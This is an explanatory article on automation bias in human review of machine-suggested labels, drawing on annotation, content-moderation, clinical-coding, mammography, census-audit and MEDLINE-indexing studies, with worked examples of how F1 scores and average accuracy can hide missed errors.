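Some evidence also suggests that the model and the crowd understood some labels differently. GPT-4 agreed more closely with Meta's Llama than either model did with the unaided crowd. This could mean that both models read the quotes more thoroughly than people did, or that they shared an interpretation most people wouldn't choose. Such differences can change an analyst's conclusions. Unaided majorities applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to only 4 of the 200 quotes, fewer than any other reason based on the speaker's own motives. When annotators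 could see GPT-4's list, majorities applied the label to 19 quotes, as many as "Getting back to normal". A health department that relied on the reviewed labels might put far more of its budget into publishing data about vaccines.

### Grading a model on labels it helped to write

Researchers often use human-reviewed labels as a gold standard for testing models. If the reviewers saw a model's suggestions first, that model will score too well.

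A common measure for such tests is the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are also in the gold standard. Recall is the share of the gold standard's labels that the model found. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either proportion is low.

Suppose a model applies the label "Employers" to 10 quotes. People working without suggestions also apply it to 10 quotes, but only 4 of them match the model's. With their labels as the gold standard, the model's precision and recall are both 40%, so its F1 is 0.40. Now suppose a second group sees the model's labels, accepts 8 of the 10 and adds the label to 2 other quotes. With this group's labels as the gold standard, precision and recall are both 80% and F1 doubles to 0.80, although the model's labels have not changed.

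Schroeder and colleagues found almost as large a change in practice. GPT-4's average F1 was .47 when measured against labels from unaided people and .79 when measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from .44 to .79 when people saw its own suggestions. GPT-4's score rose from .28 to .82 on the label for trust in community organizations.

The second score partly measures how willing reviewers were to accept the suggestions. If they accepted every suggestion and added nothing, F1 would be 1 however bad the model was. A higher score could still reflect real improvement in the gold standard, but the score alone can't distinguish that from reviewers accepting suggestions too readily.

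Schroeder and colleagues point out that nobody recommends evaluating a model on labels it has influenced. But a team can do this unintentionally when it adds human approval to a labeling system and later treats the approved labels as ground truth.

### Copied mistakes

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, studied two annotators who marked each word of English newspaper text as a noun, adjective, verb form and so on. They labeled 50 sentences by hand and later did the same sentences with a program's labels already filled in. The program was about 96% accurate on half of the sentences and about 82% accurate on the rest.

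The more accurate annotator scored 98.1% unaided on the second half and 95.8% with the weak program's labels, or about 12 more mistakes in 523 words. Fort and Sagot thought these mistakes were so obvious that only a lapse in concentration could explain them. The less accurate annotator improved with either program, going from 94.1% to 97.1% with the better one. Some of this gain may have come from practice, since the annotator had seen the sentences before.

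The kind of mistake changed as well. The better annotator's unaided errors were scattered, but when shown the good program's labels, this annotator marked four past participles as adjectives, a mistake the program tended to make. Four words from one person are weak evidence on their own. In "Basing decisions on data", Schroeder and colleagues found a much larger shift, which makes the pattern more believable, even though nobody can say for certain that the labels in that study were wrong.

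Unlike Schroeder's crowdworkers, these annotators saved a lot of time. One annotator's time for ten sentences fell from about 7.5 minutes to 2.5, and the other's fell from 11.5 minutes to 2.5. Fort and Sagot divide the work into reading, which takes about as long however good the labels are, and correcting, which takes longer when there are more errors. Machine labels also save a lot of typing when every word needs a label. A person deciding whether a speaker mistrusts vaccines has little to type, but still has to read the quote and decide.

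### Judging posts with a label in view

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of moderation judgments with planted errors. It is about users who report illegal posts, not employed moderators. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires these users to explain why they think a post is illegal, which is difficult for people who don't know the law.

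Sekwenz and colleagues showed 450 people in Germany a mock social media feed with ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. Participants had to choose which provision of German law each illegal post broke, for example the ban on hate speech or on public incitement to crime. A third had no help. Another third saw one provision already highlighted, with a short rationale from an AI. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected. In both groups with help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

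People who saw a highlighted provision chose correctly 86.7% of the time when the AI was right and 46.0% when it was wrong. Each person's two illegal posts were variants of the same case, so differences between the posts probably don't explain most of the gap. Some of the 54% who answered wrongly may have rejected the AI's provision and picked another wrong one, so the undercorrection rate may have been somewhat lower than 54%.

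Plausible errors misled people most often. People did worse when the AI confused two closely related provisions than when it proposed one that was too broad, and they did best when its suggestion was irrelevant to the post. Beck and colleagues found a similar difference between altered digits and broken rules. In both studies, reviewers were worst at catching the errors that took some expertise to recognize.

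Arguments on both sides helped considerably when the AI was wrong. Participants who saw them got 74.0% of those posts right, even though the arguments for the wrong provision were stronger than those for the alternatives. When the AI was right, they scored 82.0%, slightly below the group shown a highlighted answer, and took a median of 236 seconds, compared with 204 for that group. The difference in accuracy on those posts could be due to chance. If it is real, and if these percentages stayed the same at other error rates, the highlighted answer would give higher overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about 14% of the time. The arguments are therefore most useful on difficult posts, where the AI is least reliable.

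Explanations also can't help people who don't read them. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023), people labeled tweets before and after seeing explanations from an older language model. The explanations misled some of them about both hateful and harmless tweets. With long explanations that gave both sides, the error rate fell when the researchers excluded people who hadn't scrolled to the end. Those who did scroll were probably more careful to begin with, so this doesn't prove that reading the whole text helped.

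One-sided explanations can be persuasive whether or not the label is reliable. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 crowdworkers to classify political news articles as left, center or right, then showed them GPT-4's label with an explanation. The odds that someone changed their answer were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one. People became more confident even when GPT-4's label didn't match the reference label. But the reference labels described the publisher's political leaning, and a left-leaning newspaper can publish a neutral article, so moving away from the reference label wasn't necessarily a mistake.

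Explanations can also have no effect. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (2024) describes an experiment in which social media moderators worked with a simulated model that was right on 80% of posts, counting a correct label with a wrong explanation as an error. Structured explanations saved the moderators 1.34 seconds per post. Generic ones saved no time, probably because the moderators ignored them.

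People sometimes ignore machine suggestions too. In *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026), 232 crowdworkers judged whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. All saw a label from one demographic group of human annotators. For some conversations they also saw an AI model's prediction, and their accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 49.8% without it. The model's predictions were the most informative help available, so participants would have done better to rely on them more. Accuracy rose to 60.9% when, instead of the prediction, they saw short descriptions of features in the conversation that the first group's label tended to miss.

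Several differences might explain why suggestions had much more influence in Sekwenz's experiment than in Guo's. Few people know German criminal law, but most have an opinion about what is toxic. Guo's participants also saw a human label that could contradict the AI's prediction, and the prediction came without a rationale. The experiments also defined accuracy differently. Guo and colleagues treated the majority view of a large pool of annotators as the right answer, so they scored participants as wrong even when they sincerely disagreed with the majority.

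*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), which presents a collection of hate speech examples for training AI, includes a test of whether a model's hints influence annotators. Annotators who had labeled posts with hints then labeled 500 new posts without them. Their agreement with one another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.59 with hints and 0.57 without. The researchers concluded that the hints had a negligible influence. But annotators could agree with one another equally often in both conditions and still have moved toward the model's labels when they saw its hints. Detecting that would require comparing the annotators' labels with the model's, as Schroeder and colleagues did.

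### From short sessions to working queues

These percentages can't be used to estimate how many errors a hospital coder or a cataloger misses. In the experiments on emissions figures and illegal posts, half or more of the scored suggestions were wrong. When errors are rarer, reviewers may miss more of the altered digits that crowdworkers usually caught. The sessions were also short, taking Sekwenz's participants 10 to 15 minutes and Schroeder's about 35, so they provide little evidence of how people review at the end of a working day or after a hundred days with the same software.

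Expertise helps reviewers catch machine errors. A trained emissions analyst would surely catch more than 31% of the errors that depend on the rules, and Fort and Sagot cite earlier work on Hindi and Bangla in which machine labels influenced trained annotators less than untrained ones. But the better annotator in their own study did worse with a weak program than without one. Professionals may still be less attentive when they are given a suggestion, even if they need it less.

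The interview quotes and political articles often have no single right label, so Schroeder and Wang could measure how far people moved toward the machine's suggestions, but not how often they should have resisted them.

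## Trials with clinical coders and clinicians

The main trials of coding software report coders' speed and average accuracy but not what coders did when the software was wrong, so they don't show whether professional coders catch more wrong suggestions than crowdworkers do. Better evidence comes from experiments in which clinicians labeled medical notes or read mammograms.

### From discharge note to payment

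Computer-assisted coding usually starts with the discharge summary, which a doctor writes when a patient leaves the hospital. Lu, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups*, give an example from a hospital in Kaohsiung. The patient came in with abdominal pain, and the final diagnosis was sepsis from an abscess, due to an infected surgical site. The software uses the summary to estimate how likely each code is to apply. It displays the most likely codes alongside the summary, lab results and imaging reports, and the coder enters the final codes.

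Easy-ICD, the Norwegian tool, lists five codes from a language model trained on Swedish hospital records and up to two from a simpler program that looks for wording similar to the official code descriptions. The coder can also search for codes that aren't on the list. The differences between codes can be small. Chomutare, Lamproudis and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Quality of ICD-10 (International Statistical Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision) Coding*, point out that "Other diseases of tongue" and "Disease of tongue, unspecified" have separate codes.

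Codes affect payment because insurers in many countries pay a set amount for each type of hospital stay, called a diagnosis-related group or DRG. The principal diagnosis, the main reason for the admission, puts the stay in a broad category such as respiratory disease. Secondary diagnoses then determine the group within that category. In the United States, a recorded complication can move the stay into a higher-paying group.

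Lu and colleagues compared their software's codes with coders' final codes for 2,632 stays in early 2023. The two sets matched completely for 17% of stays. For another 50%, the software found the principal diagnosis but got at least one secondary diagnosis wrong, and for 28% it missed the principal diagnosis. In 12 clinical departments, payment weights based on the software's codes differed significantly from those based on the coders' codes.

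These coders weren't approving whole lists without looking. But the comparison counts any mistake they accepted as agreement, so it can't show how many errors they missed.

### Three trials of coding software

Chomutare and colleagues had 15 people in Norway and Sweden each code 20 discharge summaries in one sitting, ten long ones and then ten short ones. One group coded the long summaries by hand and the short ones with Easy-ICD, and the other group did the reverse.

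| | Long notes | Short notes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine coders | By hand: 270 seconds, 62% correct | With Easy-ICD: 119 seconds, 70% correct |
| Six coders | With Easy-ICD: 121.5 seconds, 67% correct | By hand: 101.5 seconds, 60% correct |

Chomutare and colleagues estimate that Easy-ICD cut the median time to code a long note by 123 seconds, or 46%, compared with coding by hand. On short notes, the median time was slightly longer with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy was higher with the tool on both long and short notes, but chance could explain these gains too. On long notes, the results are compatible with anything from an 11-percentage-point loss in accuracy to a 20-point gain.

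The saving of 46% may be too high, because it compares different people. The group of six was faster on long notes, with the tool, but also on short notes, without it. A larger share of its coders had over five years' experience. If Easy-ICD saves the same share of time on notes of any length, these medians imply a saving of about 27%, and the rest of the gap is due to the group of six being quicker. Chomutare and colleagues prefer the explanation that the tool helps mainly with long notes. That is plausible, since long notes have more text to search, but with only 15 coders the trial can't separate the two explanations.

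In a much larger trial during normal work at the Kaohsiung hospital, Dai, Li and colleagues (2026) followed ten certified coders over 13 weeks in late 2024 and analyzed 10,688 summaries (*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding*). An eleventh coder, who was close to retirement, refused to use the AI and withdrew. Each week, a rotating schedule assigned each coder to work by hand or with one of three models: an older neural network called HAN, PubMedGPT-2, or BioMistral, a medical language model. Coders knew whether they had AI help but not which model provided it.

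Coders were significantly faster with every model than by hand. PubMedGPT-2 saved the most time, followed by BioMistral and HAN. These time savings don't match the models' accuracy. Measured against the coders' final codes, BioMistral had an F1 of 0.75, PubMedGPT-2 0.53 and HAN 0.22. It is odd that a model as inaccurate as HAN saved any time. Part of the reason may be that the hand-coded summaries came disproportionately from the start of the trial. Coders did 63% of their summaries by hand in October but only 9% in December. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that changes in workload or staffing could have affected the times.

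The coders' satisfaction followed accuracy more closely than speed. In 1,947 ratings, they were happiest with BioMistral and least happy with HAN. They didn't know which model they were using, so they had probably noticed that some suggestions were worse than others. Coders with less than ten years' experience tended to be less satisfied, contrary to what Dai and colleagues had expected, but with only ten coders, the personalities of two or three could explain the pattern.

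Dai and colleagues conclude that AI assistance maintained accuracy, but they don't compare the accuracy of coders working with and without it. The models' F1 scores can't substitute for this comparison because, like GPT-4's scores in Schroeder's experiment, they depend partly on how readily people accepted the suggestions.

An older Taiwanese trial did measure coders against an independent standard, the answers of the department's most experienced coder. In *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), eight hospital coders each coded ten cases without suggestions and then five different cases with them. The median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922, while the median time stayed at about 5 minutes 40 seconds.

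Six coders improved and two got slightly worse. The weakest coder gained the most, rising from 0.652 to 0.892, while the strongest fell from 0.980 to 0.951. The model's F1 was only 0.715 on records from another hospital. If it did about as well on these cases, the coders must have corrected many of its errors, because accepting every suggestion would have left them with the model's score. But the coders all worked without suggestions first, and the cases changed between the two parts, so practice or easier charts could explain some of the improvement.

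### How a better average can hide missed errors

None of these trials reports accuracy separately for cases in which the software was wrong. Without that figure, a rise in average accuracy is compatible with a fall in the catch rate. Average accuracy is

A = (1 − p)R + pW

where p is again the share of wrong suggestions, R is the reviewer's accuracy when the suggestion is right, and W is their accuracy when it is wrong. Suppose each note needs one code and the software gets 20% of notes wrong:

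| Coder's accuracy | Software right (80% of notes) | Software wrong (20% of notes) | All notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 75% | 50% | 70% |
| With suggestions | 95% | 25% | 81% |

The average rises by 11 percentage points even though the coder now correctly codes only half as many of the notes that are difficult for the software. When the software is more accurate, a larger loss on its wrong suggestions can go unnoticed in the average. If only 5% of suggestions are wrong, a 2-point gain on the other 95% cancels a 38-point loss on the wrong ones.

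A hospital might reasonably accept this trade, since fewer of its codes are wrong overall. But it can't count on the same gain if the software gets worse. In the example, suggestions begin to lower average accuracy once more than 44% of them are wrong. The software's accuracy can also vary a lot between hospitals. The best version of BioMistral had an F1 of 0.78 in Kaohsiung and 0.64 at a second Taiwanese hospital, where doctors organized their notes differently.

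Researchers may already have the data to calculate a catch rate for Easy-ICD, because the software logged whether participants accepted, changed or ignored each suggestion. In their 2024 protocol, Chomutare and colleagues planned to examine how often coders adopted wrong suggestions, but the 2025 trial report says that the team carried out no additional analyses.

### Clinicians labeling medical notes

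Levy, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) examined right and wrong suggestions separately in *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making*. They paid 18 clinicians $20 an hour to find medical terms in hospital notes and link each one to a concept in a vocabulary of more than 400,000. Most were third- or fourth-year medical students, and the rest were recent medical school graduates. Each spent about eight hours on the work, much longer than the crowdworkers in earlier experiments.

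In one part of the study, one group of clinicians worked without suggestions, and a second saw a list of ten possible concepts whenever they highlighted a term. A third group also saw lists, but the researchers had secretly removed the right concept from some of them. All three groups could always search the full vocabulary.

When the model's own error left the right concept off the list, clinicians kept searching more than 80% of the time. They found about as many right answers as people working without suggestions, so the bad lists did little harm. The errors were mostly on terms where clinicians had learned to expect the model to fail.

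The lists misled clinicians more when the researchers had removed the correct answer. Clinicians searched less often and correctly labeled only 53% of these terms, compared with 76% for people without suggestions. Some chose a close but incorrect match, such as linking "echo" to ultrasonography instead of echocardiogram. The lower accuracy on these terms did not show in the overall results, because across all terms the median clinician found 76% with or without suggestions.

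In another part, the software marked terms in advance and filled in a concept for each. About 15% of these concepts were wrong. The median clinician accepted 17% of the wrong ones unchanged, which is much better than most crowdworkers did in the earlier experiments. The clinicians had practiced on examples with a realistic share of errors and received feedback, which may have helped.

A careful look would often have caught the errors they missed. Ten accepted "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, as the label for a patient's persistent cough. The screen showed the concept's type, and one click would have brought up the definition. Warnings that the model had low confidence in a label made no noticeable difference, and clinicians admitted paying little attention to them.

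Clinicians differed widely, with one accepting 8% of the wrong labels and another 58%. The one who accepted 8% had been below average at the task in the first part of the study, while the one who accepted 58% had been above average. Skill at the task and skill at catching the machine's errors seem to be partly separate, although 18 people are too few to rule out a link. Clinicians who worked very fast tended to make more errors.

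Suggestions also affected how clinicians labeled the unmarked text. They labeled 58% of the terms that the software had not, while people working without pre-filled labels found 74% of the same kind of term. The clinicians all believed that the pre-filled labels had made these other terms easier to find. One reported double-checking for unmarked passages, but the share of such terms this person found had fallen from 63% to 37%. If a hospital asked its coders whether they still read the whole chart, they could sincerely give a wrong answer.

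A coder with the same habit could correct every wrong code on the list and still submit an incomplete chart. Software vendors and hospitals that measure only what coders do with the displayed codes will miss these omissions.

### Radiologists given the wrong answer

The clinicians in Levy's study were near the start of their careers. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested whether long experience protects reviewers better. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating presented as an AI's. The first ten ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

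| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The last column combines the other two, weighted by the number of images. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to Inside Precision Medicine, but rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the AI was wrong. The AI's ratings were right 70% of the time, so inexperienced radiologists would have done better by accepting all of them, and the most experienced scored only slightly above 70%. Most groups accepted many of the AI's wrong ratings and overruled about a fifth of its right ones.

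The drop from 82% to 45.5% overstates the harm done by the wrong ratings, because some of the gap comes from correct ratings helping the radiologists on the other 28 images. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how often they would have misread the 12 wrongly rated images unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that the figures don't apply directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

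A newer experiment avoids both problems. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham. Ten professional mammogram readers judged the same images without help and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marks suspicious areas. For cancers the tool failed to mark, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less closely.

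By contrast, when the tool marked a harmless area, readers correctly cleared 39% of the images, up from 21% when they worked alone. Perhaps being able to inspect and dismiss a mark reassured them about the rest of the image. Professional reviewers may therefore be better at rejecting a machine's false alarms than at noticing what it has overlooked, as Levy's results also suggest.

However, less experienced readers don't always dismiss false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable with or without AI.

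Coders should have an advantage over radiologists because they can often find a sentence that settles the question, while a radiologist has to judge an ambiguous image. Long experience may therefore matter less in coding than in radiology, and taking the time to open the document may matter more.

### When a wrong code raises the bill

Nobody in these experiments profited from a wrong label. In a hospital, an unsupported secondary diagnosis can bring in extra money, and missing a real complication loses revenue. The hospital loses from an unsupported code only if somebody finds it later. Lu and colleagues list deadlines and the need to optimize payment groups among the pressures on coders. A coder under pressure to optimize payment has less reason to question a suggestion that raises the payment than one that lowers it.

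American insurers say AI is already pushing bills up. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analyzed hospital claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from 2022 to 2025. The share of admissions coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others. They estimate that more intensive coding accounted for about a fifth of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member between 2023 and 2024.

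The main example is anemia caused by blood loss around childbirth. At hospitals where this diagnosis grew fastest, it rose from 4.0% to 12.3% of maternity admissions, while blood transfusions, a common treatment, rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. At other hospitals, the diagnosis rose only from 7.9% to 8.2%.

By September 2026, the insurers' national association had estimated the added cost of complex coding at $942 million for 2023 to 2025. About 70% came from secondary diagnoses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026). The association argued that AI is well suited to finding diagnoses that can rest on a single lab value. According to Muoio's *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026), the association's vice president of clinical affairs, Razia Hashmi, accepted that some of the increase might be correct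 coding but thought upcoding, or billing for more severe illness than the patient has, was more likely.

The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) instead attributes the trend to an older and sicker population, changes in coding rules, and the movement of simpler cases out of hospital wards. The association says that AI makes coding more accurate and that human validation "remains essential". It also accuses insurers of automatically cutting payments without reading the records, and of exaggerating their own members' illnesses to get more from Medicare. Companies that sell the billing tools blame the payment system rather than AI (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*).

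The transfusion figures can't settle this dispute. Diagnoses would rise while treatment stayed the same if software found real but mild anemia that coders used to overlook, but also if hospitals were upcoding. The hospitals where diagnoses rose fastest started at about half the rate of the others, so some of their increase could be catching up, though they ended well above them.

An insurer's audit of patients' charts is more informative. It examined maternity cases at a hospital system where the share of maternity admissions with an anemia diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases met the clinical criteria. An aging population can't explain such a rise among women giving birth, and the diagnosis grew much more slowly at other hospitals in the same market. But the insurer had a financial interest in the result, used its own obstetrician, and chose one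 of the most extreme hospital systems in the country.

The evidence that AI caused the increase is weaker. Wennberg and colleagues rely on the fact that hospitals were adopting AI tools as complex coding grew, and they don't compare hospitals that used coding software with those that didn't. They also cite studies that found similar trends between 2012 and 2019, when people did the coding by hand. Tools that turn doctors' conversations with patients into notes also became more common during the same period, and more detailed notes could produce more codes whatever software the coders used.

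Neither side reports how often coders reject the software's suggested codes. At the audited hospital system, most of the anemia codes failed the insurer's test but still reached the bill, either because nobody checked them or because someone checked and approved them. A hospital could investigate by having a sample of charts recoded without suggestions, then comparing how often the original coders caught wrong codes that raised the payment with how often they caught wrong codes that didn't. If they caught a much smaller share of the errors that raised the payment, inattention alone probably wouldn't explain the difference.

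## Audits and working records from census offices and libraries

Long before computers proposed any labels, census offices learned that reviewers let mistakes through. Their clerks checked codes that other clerks had assigned, so automation bias can't explain the errors the checkers missed. Libraries have since collected decades of records on people working with machine suggestions, but most show how often people agreed with the machine, not how many errors they missed.

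### The Swedish audit of 1967

Statistics Sweden used dependent review for its 1965 census, meaning the checker could see the first clerk's code. According to Lyberg's *Quality Control of Coding Operations at Statistics Sweden* (1986), the office more or less took this method for granted until results from the US Census Bureau raised doubts about it.

In 1967 the office audited a sample of forms that had already gone through the check. Three especially skilled coders coded each form again, without knowing what the others had chosen. If at least two agreed, the auditors treated their code as correct. If all three differed, an expert decided. To count errors before and after the check, the auditors compared this code with the first clerk's code and with the one that remained after the check.

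Lyberg gives detailed counts for two questions on one group of forms. A person's relationship to the head of the household took a one-digit code and was easy to classify. The industry they worked in took a three-digit code and was much harder.

| | Cases compared | Wrong before the check | Wrong after the check | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship to head of household | 1,147 | 19 (1.7%) | 9 (0.8%) | 53% |
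| Industry | 548 | 80 (14.6%) | 53 (9.7%) | 34% |

The easy question is more revealing because the three skilled coders disagreed on only 5 of 1,152 cases. A checker who read the form carefully should therefore almost always have found the right code. Nearly half of the errors remained after checking, which suggests that the checkers often didn't look closely. But there were only 19 errors, so the true reduction in errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%.

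Industry was hard to code even for the skilled coders, who were unanimous on only 86% of cases. The checkers would therefore probably have made some of the 53 remaining mistakes if they had coded the forms themselves. The audit can't show how many, because nobody asked the checkers to code the same forms without seeing the first code. Saving effort, anchoring on the first code and the difficulty of the task could all have contributed to the mistakes.

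These reductions may understate the catch rates, because a checker can also spoil a correct code. The 27 fewer errors on industry could mean that checkers fixed 27 and spoiled none, or that they fixed 37 and spoiled 10. The catch rate for industry was therefore at least 34%.

Lyberg has another reason to think the audit makes the checkers look worse than they were. When the skilled coders split two to one, the auditors marked a clerk wrong for agreeing with the outvoted coder, even though that code may have been defensible. Lyberg also reports cases in which a skilled coder who saw the same items again after a break changed more than 10% of the codes, and concludes that complex coding has no true experts.

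Drawing on this audit and other studies, Statistics Sweden adopted a rule of thumb that checkers who can see the first code leave about 50% of wrong codes unchanged. The rule is useful for planning, but the actual share varies, as it did between the two questions in the audit.

In the 1965 census, checking cost more than 20% as much as the original coding. Lyberg argues that this was not a waste, because people work more carefully when they know about a quality check. That is plausible, but the audit had no unchecked clerks for comparison. Many of the remaining errors cancel out in national totals, but they can look like job changes when a survey follows people over time. A 1965 study of the Swedish labor force survey found that only 40% of the recorded moves between major occupational groups had happened.

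### Putting the better coders first

Lyberg argues that offices should give the first coding to their best staff and the checking to their weaker staff, the reverse of the usual practice. Suppose one group of clerks makes errors on 20% of items and another on 10%, and each group catches half of the errors in the work it checks. After the check, 10% of the codes are still wrong if the weaker group codes first, compared with 5% if the better group does.

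The example assumes that good coders are no better than weak ones at catching other people's mistakes. If the weaker group catches 50%, the better group would have to catch 75% for the usual order to do equally well. Lyberg says the evaluations found that the share of errors caught was fairly stable, and the clinicians' results in Levy's study also suggest that skill at a task and skill at checking it are partly separate. Planners proposed the change for both the 1965 and 1970 censuses, but managers resisted it.

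By the same arithmetic, when software does the first coding, money is better spent on better software than on more skilled reviewers. This assumes that reviewers will still catch the same share of errors as the software improves, and the research on rare errors gives some reason to doubt that they will.

### Coding the same item twice

In independent review, the checker does not see the first code. In the 1960 US census, three coders separately coded each item under review, and the majority code stood. In 1970, the American and Swedish censuses saved money by starting with two coders and bringing in a third only when the two disagreed. If two coders disagree on 15% of items, this method averages 2.15 codings per item instead of three.

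That is still far more work than glancing at an existing code. On paper forms, the office also had to cover the first code, copy the form or have coders write on separate sheets. Results came back later, so supervisors were slower to notice when a coder's work was getting worse. The method was too expensive for Statistics Sweden to use throughout the 1970 census. By 1986, however, the office had largely replaced dependent review with it, because it found more errors and gave more believable estimates of how many there were.

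Two people can still make the same mistake independently. Lyberg repeats an example from coding causes of death. Under the instructions, a certain diagnosis gets code 111, but a later instruction changes this to 123 if a second diagnosis is also present. Two coders who stop reading after the first instruction will outvote a careful one, and the office will record an error against the coder who was right. Staff at the US health department tested whether poor coders make good ones look worse in this way and found that they didn't, though Lyberg thinks it must happen occasionally. In one series of tests on occupation coding, an expert judged the agreed code wrong in 0.7% to 1.8% of cases, which is small compared with the errors that usually remain after dependent review.

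Some of the largest improvements had little to do with reviewers. The error rate for occupation fell from 13.5% in the 1970 Swedish census to almost 8% in 1975, after the office merged categories that people's answers couldn't separate, such as tailors and dressmakers. In a study of the labor force survey, only about 24% of wrong industry codes were entirely the coder's fault. Most of the others came from the classification or the aids coders used to apply it, and a more attentive checker with the same aids would often have made the same mistake.

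Statistics Sweden later used blind coding mainly to measure quality. Svensson's *Coding of survey responses* describes the routine for 2011. For manual coding, a second person recodes at least 5% of records without seeing the first code, and the office resolves any differences. It samples enough of each coder's work to identify people who need training. The office checks computer-assigned codes in the same blind way at least once every three years. Most records are never checked, but the office can estimate how many are wrong. It had not yet decided what error rate would be unacceptable.

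### Suggestions for MEDLINE's indexers

Over time, the US National Library of Medicine has used almost every way of dividing indexing work between people and software. It runs MEDLINE, an index of medical journal articles, and describes each article with headings from a fixed vocabulary called MeSH. Human indexers typically assigned 10 to 15 headings after reading the full article. The library's software, the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), works mainly from the title and abstract.

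The National Library of Medicine's *A MEDLINE Indexing Experiment Using Terms Suggested by MTI* (2002) describes a 1997 test in which indexers saw a record with the machine's headings already selected. They went through the headings much as they would correct a novice's work. The library disliked this result because correcting the list added to the indexers' mental work and they couldn't treat the suggestions as mere advice. The result is encouraging for catching errors, because these professionals didn't simply leave pre-selected answers in place, as many crowdworkers did. However, they knew that they were taking part in a test.

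For the next test, in 2002, the library put the suggestions in a separate window. Ten volunteers each indexed one journal issue and could pick headings from a list of about 25 per article. Of the 7,216 headings suggested for 272 articles, 2,099 (29%) appeared in the published records.

The library got the 29% figure by comparing MTI's suggestions with the finished records, so it measures overlap rather than how often indexers accepted a suggestion. An indexer who had already decided on "Child" and typed it in counts the same as one who would never have thought of it without the list. The figure also depends on how many headings MTI suggests. The finished records had 3,851 headings in total, so even if MTI had suggested every one of them, only 53% of its suggestions could have matched.

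The other 5,117 suggestions were not all mistakes that indexers had caught. The library asked the indexers to rate 809 highly ranked suggestions they hadn't used. They rated about a third as unrelated to the article, but almost as many as closely related. Often the suggestion was just too general, like "diabetes" for an article about type 2 diabetes.

The indexers' comments give some evidence of influence that the counts do not show. One indexer wrote, "I found myself considering terms that I ordinarily wouldn't have indexed", and was tempted to add overlapping headings. Four indexers went back and added a heading after seeing it in the questionnaire about unused suggestions. They may have been correcting an oversight or giving in to the questionnaire's prompting, and someone would have to re-examine those articles to find out which.

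### What use of the software shows

The library put MTI into daily use in 2002. Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman (2017), in *12 years on*, report that indexers consulted its suggestions for 16% of articles that year and 62% in 2014, based on a log that shows only that somebody opened them. They argue that this proves the tool's usefulness, because contract indexers are paid by the article and wouldn't spend time on a tool that didn't help. But being paid by the article also gives indexers a reason to accept plausible headings without checking them.

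Ruiz and Aronson's *User-centered Evaluation of the Medical Text Indexing (MTI) System* reports a 2007 survey in which 28 of the 48 indexers who replied used MTI for at least half of their articles. These regular users mostly wanted to save typing and check for headings they had missed. Seventeen of them said that MTI made them more productive, and three disagreed. Yet only six had confidence in the accuracy of its suggestions, while 14 did not. Twelve said that it encouraged them to add unnecessary headings, and eight disagreed.

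People can evidently rely on a tool every day without trusting it, which works well if the distrust leads them to check its suggestions. Some supervisors weren't sure that it did, and used MTI's list to see whether their indexers were relying on it too heavily. Comparing a finished record with the list is a quick way to find suspicious cases, but a close match may only mean that the software did well on that article.

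The share of suggestions that appeared in the final record rose from 30% in 2007 to 60% in 2014, partly because the library began showing fewer suggestions. *The road from manual to automatic semantic indexing of biomedical literature* (Krithara, Mork and colleagues, 2023) reports that indexers complained around 2010 that the long lists made them doubt their own work and reread articles to see whether they had missed something. The library cut the weaker suggestions, and the share jumped from 30% to 50% almost at once. An organization that tracked only this share might have thought that its indexers had suddenly become less critical.

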